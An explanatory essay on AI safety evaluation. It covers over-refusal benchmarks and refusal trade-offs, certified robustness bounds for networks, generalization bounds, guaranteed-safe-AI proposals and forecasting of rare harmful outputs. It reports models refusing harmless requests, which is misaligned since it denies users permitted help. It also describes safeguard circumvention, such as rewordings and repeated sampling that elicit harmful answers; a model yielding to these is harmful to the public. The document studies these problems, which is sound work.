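Language models also decline requests they could fulfil, because the answer might help someone cause harm. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so such a test doesn't distinguish a careful model from a useless one. Testers therefore add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 safe requests, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 model, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe requests. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains about 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. The models apparently differed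 more in how readily they refused than in how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Refusals of ordinary harmless requests have since become much rarer. Anthropic reported rates below 1% for the Claude 4 models it released in 2025. These rates aren't directly comparable with Llama 2's 38%, because the rate depends heavily on how closely the harmless requests resemble harmful ones.

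Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will refuse 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten out of eleven refusals will be mistakes.

Refusing many legitimate requests may still be the right policy if the harm is severe enough. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, if helping one attacker is 1,000 times as bad as turning away one legitimate user, the model should refuse whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. This could justify many mistaken refusals on questions about growing dangerous viruses, but very few on questions about household chemicals. The calculation should count only the harm that a refusal prevents, which is small if the attacker can easily find the answer elsewhere.

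Developers can reduce this conflict by training models to give the safe part of an answer. OpenAI described this approach, which it calls safe completion, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The training reward multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, so dangerous answers and bare refusals both earn little. A model can earn more by explaining what it won't provide and offering general information or a safer alternative. For example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework mixture might get advice on safety standards without the figure.

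A partial answer can inform a legitimate user without helping an attacker much, but only if the model can identify which details are dangerous. An attacker could also assemble a dangerous answer from several individually harmless replies. A test that scores one reply at a time would not detect this.

### What happens to the person who asked

After a system declines to answer, people may guess, search the web, ask someone else or give up. Scoring the unanswered question as zero doesn't account for this. Suppose a system is 70% sure of an answer and the confidence threshold t is 0.9, so under Chow's rule it abstains. If the user then acts on a guess that has a 40% chance of being right, abstaining doubles the risk of a mistake from 30% to 60%. If the user instead asks a doctor who is right 95% of the time, abstaining reduces the risk to 5%.

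When the person will act either way, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − t on average, and a fallback with probability f scores f − t, so t no longer affects the choice. The system should answer whenever p is higher than f, and should tell the user how uncertain it is. Abstaining is therefore safest for people who have somebody better to ask or can wait without serious harm.

The harm from refusing to answer falls mainly on the user, while the developer avoids blame for a bad answer. A harmful answer leaves a record that a journalist or court can examine. If a model refuses to discuss an overdose and the person who asked doesn't call for help, the developer will probably never know. A developer that judges safety by complaints about its model's answers will therefore tend to make the model too cautious.

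Declining a question makes a system less unhelpful if it passes the question to a more capable system. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide whether to attempt a problem or hand it over before answering. For one model on maths problems, reinforcement learning raised the quality of these decisions from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, without reducing its ability to solve the problems. Simpler training on labels alone left the same model with 13% of its original performance.

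Yang and colleagues counted a maths problem as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts was correct. By this standard, a model could be right to take on a problem that it gets wrong four times out of five. That is acceptable if someone can check the answers, but not if the user has to rely on the first one.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) explicitly assume that declining carries no penalty for systems that check scientific claims against evidence. With no penalty, Chow's rule says a system should answer only when it is certain, so they have to control the answer rate separately. The assumption is reasonable if a scientist can leave a claim open until better evidence arrives.

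Declining to answer is less reasonable when an owner has a sick dog and a bottle of prednisone and must decide on a dose today. A model that invents a weight could cause an overdose, and one that refuses to discuss medication leaves the owner to guess. A model that asks how much the dog weighs has also abstained, by Kirichenko and colleagues' definition, but the owner can reply with the weight and get the right dose.

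## How tight are proved bounds on neural networks?

When a program for verifying neural networks fails to prove that a network is safe, it usually hasn't shown that the network is unsafe either. The network may have a fault, or the bounds that the program computed may be too loose to settle the question.

Developers accept this because a search for faults can miss them. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a network that correctly read a handwritten eight. An attack that altered the pixels step by step, within set limits, failed to cause a mistake after 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limits that made the network read the image as a two.

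### Interval bound propagation

For an image classifier, interval bound propagation carries lower and upper limits forward through the network as follows:

1. Each pixel value starts with an interval that covers every permitted change. If a value of 100 may change by up to 8, its interval is 92 to 108.
2. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. The midpoint of each new interval comes from the old midpoints in the same way. Its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight, ignoring minus signs.
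3. A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The verifier applies it to both ends of the interval, so −3 to 5 becomes 0 to 5.
4. At the end, each label has an interval for its score. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The limits always hold, but they can be much too wide.

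Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their intervals gives a range of 0 to 2. But the sum equals |x|, which never exceeds 1. Adding the intervals treats the terms as independent, when in fact they can't both equal 1, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. If a safety rule required the sum to stay below 1.5, the network would satisfy it, but a verifier using these intervals couldn't prove that.

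A verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the problem into cases, though this takes more computation. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the sum lies between 0 and 1. The sum also lies between 0 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually get an exact answer, but each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so fifty of them could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

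The looseness can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose both coordinates of a square run from −1 to 1, and a layer rotates the square by 45 degrees. The square now stands on one corner and reaches 1.41 (the square root of 2) in each direction. Intervals can only describe upright boxes, so the verifier replaces the tilted square with the upright square around it, which has twice the area. The next layer then rotates this larger square.

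| 45-degree rotations | True limits of each coordinate | Interval limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.41 | ±1.41 |
| 2 | ±1 | ±2 |
| 8 | ±1 | ±16 |
| 20 | ±1 | ±1,024 |

Twenty rotations make two and a half full turns, which return the square to itself, yet the interval limits have grown 1,024-fold. The verifier could get exact limits here by first combining the rotations into a single half-turn, but the ReLU units between the layers of a real network prevent this.

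### Training networks to be easy to bound

Gowal and colleagues responded by penalising networks during training for the worst scores the intervals allowed, as well as for ordinary mistakes. They began with no permitted change to the image and raised the limit slowly, because training was otherwise unstable.

The new method was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The best earlier method had left 78.2% of test images without a proof that the network would classify them correctly. The new method reduced this to 68.0%. The intervals alone gave 68.4%, almost the same as a solver that needs far more computation, so training had produced a network for which this normally loose method gave tight bounds.

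Some tighter methods bound each unit with linear functions of the inputs, which preserve part of the dependence between units. These methods prove more about ordinary networks than intervals do, but training with them often produces worse results than training with intervals. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) examines this finding, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes it to the shape of the penalty that training reduces in small steps. With tighter methods, the penalty can jump suddenly and has more places where training gets stuck.

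Newer training methods use bounds that aren't valid. For example, one computes interval bounds over a small box around a suspected worst case and ignores the rest of the permitted region. The final guarantee is still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

Some of the looseness is unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a legitimate robustness requirement that can't be proved with interval arithmetic. The theorem applies when the regions around the points may come arbitrarily close to touching.

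A second theorem leaves gaps between the regions but covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points are two units apart, their labels alternate, and the label must stay the same within a distance α of each point. Interval bounds can't prove this for 2/α + 5 points or more, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.5, the proof fails for nine points, although such a network can classify them all robustly.

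Earlier theorems were more encouraging, showing that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate other functions closely. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a positive result for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. These results are compatible with the three-point theorem, because a close approximation can still be wrong in a narrow strip where the label changes. They don't guarantee that training will find the networks they describe.

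### How much accuracy certification costs

A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the image alters the answer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report some of the best recent figures in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first trained "teacher" networks on images altered by attacks, which makes networks harder to fool but gives no proof. They then trained "student" networks to imitate the teachers while keeping the students' interval limits tight.

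| Images and permitted change | Teacher, ordinary accuracy | Teacher, under attack | Student, ordinary accuracy | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Comparing attacks with proofs shows how tight the bounds are. A network's true accuracy under the worst permitted changes can't be higher than its accuracy under attack or lower than its certified accuracy. For the student in the second row, true accuracy therefore lies between 35.8% and 36.7%, so a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy by less than one percentage point.

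For the teacher in the same row, the true figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to 42.0%. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and proved nothing about any of them. Melis and colleagues therefore report a certified accuracy of about 0%, but ten images are weak evidence. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but this has not been proved.

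The student's provable robustness comes with much lower accuracy. It classifies only 53.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary networks had passed 95% by 2021.

Progress on the larger changes has been slow. Certified accuracy at 8/255 was 32.0% in 2018 and is 35.8% for the student, although a network with a specialised design has reached 40.4%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared old and new training methods after tuning each one carefully. Most earlier papers had compared a single version of each method, even though a developer can usually trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. This paper mapped the best combinations of the two that each method could reach. At 8/255, it found only marginal improvement since interval training began, but gains at smaller changes were larger than earlier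 papers had suggested.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use to report results, and that every method did worse when tuned on separate images. The individual proofs are still valid, but the share of images with a proof overstates what the method would achieve on new ones. The annual competition for verification programs guards against this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eight teams had to fix their programs' settings before the organisers published the final tests.

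### The largest certified networks

Verifiers that analyse a finished network in detail are usually used on small ones. The test networks in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) include three with 166,406, 416,506 and about 1.05 million parameters. Researchers have certified much larger networks by building a limit into their design.

A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network chooses between two labels according to whether a score is positive or negative. If the score is 3 and the constant is 2, no change to the input smaller than 1.5 can alter the choice.

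*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that every network built from standard layers, apart from attention layers, has a Lipschitz constant. Almost any network therefore has a valid certificate, but it is difficult to make the certified distance large enough to be useful. The usual bound on the network's constant is the product of its layers' constants. For twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is about 3,325, and the certified distance in the example shrinks from 1.5 to less than 0.001.

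Layers that act like rotations avoid this problem. A rotation doesn't change the distance between two points, so its constant is exactly 1, and twenty rotations in a row also have a constant of 1. The same rotations made the interval limits grow 1,024-fold, so how loose a bound is depends on what the verifier tracks as well as on the network.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used such layers to build networks with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one 2-billion-parameter network classified 57.0% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% for changes up to a distance of 36/255. Another, trained for changes up to a distance of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that distance. The corresponding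 figures for an earlier network with 51 million parameters were 18.8% and 14.2%.

Distance here combines the changes to all the pixels, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, where each pixel had its own limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one colour value in one pixel fully on or off. The same distance spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels changes each value by about two-thirds of a step on a scale of 0 to 255.

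The record size is also weak evidence about language models, which rely on attention layers. Attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, so Hu and colleagues replaced it with an operation that shifts information between neighbouring parts of the image.

### Compact proofs

A proof about small changes to one image covers a tiny share of the images a network might receive. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved how often a network is right across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Testing all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models, but such testing is impossible for a model with a realistic range of inputs.

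To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weight. The largest number therefore tends to dominate. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
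|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use a cruder approximation of one part of the network | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second strategy cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. It relies on a proof that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on more varied inputs related to them. The last strategy's bound is valid but almost uninformative. It guarantees a correct answer on about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, whereas a program that always answered 63 would be right on about a million (6.1%).

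Interval bounds are loose because they ignore the dependence between terms that share a variable, and the correction in the table addresses the same problem. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can consider only two variables at a time. Adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g gives a valid lower bound, but it may be loose because the two can occur at different values of y. The correction calculates the average effect of y on g and moves it from g to f before the minimums are taken, so that most of the effect of y is in a single term. In this case, the correction doubled the proved accuracy.

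Small approximation errors were the main obstacle. The researchers replaced three of a network's matrices with simple, close approximations, but a short proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was far larger than the actual error, which made the bound trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that made the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a real network, and suggest that estimates for the typical case might have to replace proofs.

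Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, and explained a layer that earlier researchers had described only by listing its outputs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The paper's proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

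Wu and colleagues also used proofs to test explanations of networks, judging each explanation by how much it tightened the bound or shortened the proof. Validity alone was not enough, because a program that always returns an accuracy of 0 would be valid. Two earlier papers had explained the same kind of network in different ways, and neither explanation on its own led to a useful bound.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features across several layers. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model, and the bounds were informative only within single layers.

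### Bounds on errors with new data

Nobody can list every photograph or text that a model might receive. Learning theory gets around this by treating the training data as a sample, and proving a limit on the error rate for new data from the same source. This is a statistical guarantee, since an unlucky sample can make it fail. One standard version is

error rate on new data ≤ error rate on training data + √((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

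Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C is the number of bits needed to describe the model in a code chosen before seeing the data. A model that takes more bits to describe can memorise more of its training examples, so the bound is higher.

Suppose a network has a million parameters of 32 bits each and is trained on 60,000 images. With δ = 0.05, the second term is 13.6, so the bound allows an error rate of more than 1,360%. If someone could compress the network to 5,000 bits, the term would fall to 0.17. With a 2% error rate on the training images, the bound would then guarantee an error rate of at most 19% on new ones.

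*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with far more parameters than training examples. The bounds apply to stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random from a range and so aren't quite the networks a developer would normally use.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters, by compressing the models heavily. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, point out that these compressed models write poor text, so the bounds didn't apply to anything people would use. Their method counts individual tokens (words or pieces of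 words) as data points instead of whole documents. This provides much more data, so the models need less compression, and the method gave non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters (LLaMA2-70B).

"Non-vacuous" is a low standard for a language model, because it only means better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives figures for two models. They measure how badly a model predicts the next token, in bits, so lower is better:

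| Model | Sample size | Measured on the sample | Proved limit for new text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing from. For GPT-2 Small, random guessing means choosing from about 50,000 tokens. The better of its two bounds guarantees that the model does at least as well as choosing from about 29,000, while its measured performance is equivalent to choosing from about 165. The bound is informative in the technical sense, but the measurement is a much better guide to how well the model predicts text.

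Developers can get tighter bounds by choosing between fewer options. If they leave the model unchanged and only search for a good prompt, ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 156 bits to describe. The second term of the formula is then about 7 percentage points with 10,000 test questions, but about 75 with 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* addresses this by favouring in advance the prompts that are more likely to work.

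Even a tight bound on prediction error wouldn't show that a model behaves safely. A model that predicts text well can predict a fraudster's emails as accurately as a doctor's advice. The bound also applies to average error, so a model could respond dangerously to one prompt in a million and barely change the average. Developers also train the model further before release, and a bound on the original model doesn't apply to the new one. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with one kind of further training, which rewards a model for answers that a program verifies as correct. Bounds for this kind of training come closer to describing behaviour, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

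### Loose bounds and irrelevant properties

A proof can be uninformative because its bound is loose, like the interval of 0 to 2 for a sum that never exceeds 1, or because it concerns the wrong property. More computation, a better verifier or a retrained network can solve only the first problem, by tightening the bound.

One way to detect an irrelevant property is to ask whether an obviously bad system would have it. A classifier that answers "frog" to every image is perfectly stable, because changing the image never changes its answer. Certified accuracy counts only stable answers that are also correct, so this classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues' first certified ImageNet network scored well above that, at 6.1%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 16.0%, compared with 51.2% for the same network after normal training.

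This safeguard works only when testers know the right answers. A hospital that runs a verifier on a new scan can learn that small changes to the scan wouldn't alter the diagnosis, but the diagnosis may still be wrong.

The changes a proof covers may also have little to do with the dangers people face. A proof that covers changes of up to 8 steps in each pixel value of a photographed road sign doesn't cover snow on the sign. It may also not cover a slight movement of the camera, which can change the pixels along an edge by much more than 8 steps.

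A property's relevance depends on the claim it is meant to support. The compact proof that guaranteed 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 800,000 inputs. That may be acceptable if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker could look for the ones that fail.

Proofs are most useful when people can state the safety requirement in terms of a system's inputs and outputs. The benchmark networks for preventing mid-air collisions take a few measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and recommend a manoeuvre. So engineers can specify which recommendations would be wrong in a given situation and use a verifier to check whether the network ever makes them. They can still write a specification that holds trivially, a problem hardware engineers also have to check for.

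Such a specification is much harder to write for a language model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about how a transformer distributes its attention for every input in a small region around a given one. This can show that a researcher's finding about one input doesn't depend on that input's exact values. But a model could attend to the same words throughout the region and give a dangerous answer every time. To rule that out, a verifier would need a mathematical definition of a dangerous answer, which a tighter bound on attention wouldn't provide.

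## Can an estimate without a guarantee be better evidence?

Researchers disagree about what to do when nobody can prove a useful bound on how often an AI system will cause harm. Some still want a guarantee and would redesign AI systems to make stronger ones possible. Others would accept an estimate without a guarantee if it is usually close to the true rate.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the case for keeping the guarantee. The systems they propose would have three parts:

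- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

For an insulin pump, the world model would predict how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might limit the chance of a dangerously low level to one in a million per day, and the verifier would prove that the pump's software keeps the risk within that limit. The proof relies on an accurate world model, so if the model leaves out exercise, the proof doesn't apply to a patient who goes running. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate effects it can't predict exactly.

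They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

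Their definition is broader than its name suggests. Besides proofs, it allows an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as computing power increases. The estimate could still be wrong with any finite amount of computing power.

The programme depends on world models that nobody has yet built for open-ended settings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn these models from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyse.

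### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound for when nobody knows which world model is right. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Each member predicts the chance that an action will cause harm. The highest prediction can't be lower than the correct member's, so it is a valid upper bound on the chance of harm.

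Some theories fit the data much worse than others, so the method drops the least plausible ones. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories that remain. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
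|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

The probability-weighted average prediction is about 1%. At α = 0.05, the method keeps A and B, and the bound is also 1%. At α = 0.004, it keeps C as well, and the bound rises to 80%.

The bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. If that prior was 10% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.005, so the guaranteed bound is 80%. A second version of the bound is easier to compute, but it gives 160% here, which is vacuous.

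Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, whose rewards depended on which of 1,024 equally likely theories was true. Any reward above a limit caused an explosion and ended the game, so high-reward actions tended to be dangerous. A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold.

With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned very little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions, and the agent exploded often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average and had no guarantee.

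A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the formula guarantees nothing. For large α, the bound exceeded the true chance of harm far more often than the formula guaranteed, but most of those cases involved the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of exploding, the bound at large α was usually too low. Bengio and colleagues list limiting excess caution without underestimating harm as an open problem.

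### Assuming independence until someone shows a connection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed an alternative that it calls heuristic arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the informal reasoning habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

For example, suppose we want to know how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are multiples of both 3 and 7. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 142 multiples of 7. These two counts guarantee only that the answer lies between 0 and 142. If the two properties are independent, 33.3% of the 142 multiples of 7 should also be multiples of 3. This gives an estimate of 47.3, and the true answer is 47.

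The same reasoning can fail badly. There are 250 multiples of 4 and 166 multiples of 6, so the estimate for multiples of both is 41.5, but the true answer is 83. The properties are connected because 4 and 6 are both even. Someone who notices this can correct the estimate. Every multiple of 6 is even, and half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so about 83 of the 166 should also be multiples of 4.

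Dalrymple and colleagues use similar arithmetic for backup safety components. If two components each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses. In their approach the developer has to justify the independence, whereas someone making a heuristic argument assumes it until somebody shows a connection.

Christiano and colleagues leave open how to formalise this reasoning into a rule for telling good arguments from spurious ones. Without such a rule, a developer could lower a risk estimate by pointing out only the connections that reduce it.

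### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton at ARC tested the idea on three small language models, using eight kinds of random input (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). They tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token, choosing tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always find no instances of the token.

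One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as likely as normal, that input counts a thousandth as much. A second approach splits the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

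Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the independence method and then ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the independence method because importance sampling fails when its search finds no input that produces the relevant output. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. But anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

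In their comparison, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. They did this because importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, which their scoring rule couldn't handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. The independence method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves in stages towards internal states that produce the token, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

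When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on two of the models and tied with the independence method on the third. The independence method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. A reviewer who mainly fears missing a danger might therefore choose the less accurate estimate.

ARC's later work avoids running the model on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with a description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and some more complicated dependencies. For networks with four hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same computation.

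The advantage was especially clear for rare events. The method's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, using the computation needed for 5,695 samples. Drawing that many samples would probably have produced no examples.

However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. Training creates structure that can break an assumption of independence, and the researchers describe trained networks as a key unsolved challenge. Depth was also a problem, since the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The choice of which dependencies to track mattered too. When the researchers removed two corrections, the method's error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

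### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests before millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst case among many requests from the worst cases in a smaller sample.

They begin by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A model that refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in a single trial but has an elicitation probability of 0.01%. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the sample and transform them as follows:

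score = −log(−log(elicitation probability))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the forecast. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in requests halves the number of zeros:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
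|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The developer would probably see no harmful answers when testing these 1,000 requests once each, but the forecast would still give a warning.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against held-back requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

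The misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the accurate 72% had been off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000.

Most of these tests also took a shortcut by measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. Repeatedly sampling whole answers is more realistic but takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that computation with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

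Their results show why single trials mislead. The model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Innocent-looking changes in wording also mattered. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and because the random split would have put rewordings of the same questions in both groups.

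### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and used those rates as forecasts.

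Most forecasts for three models were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption mainly where behaviour changed, including in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

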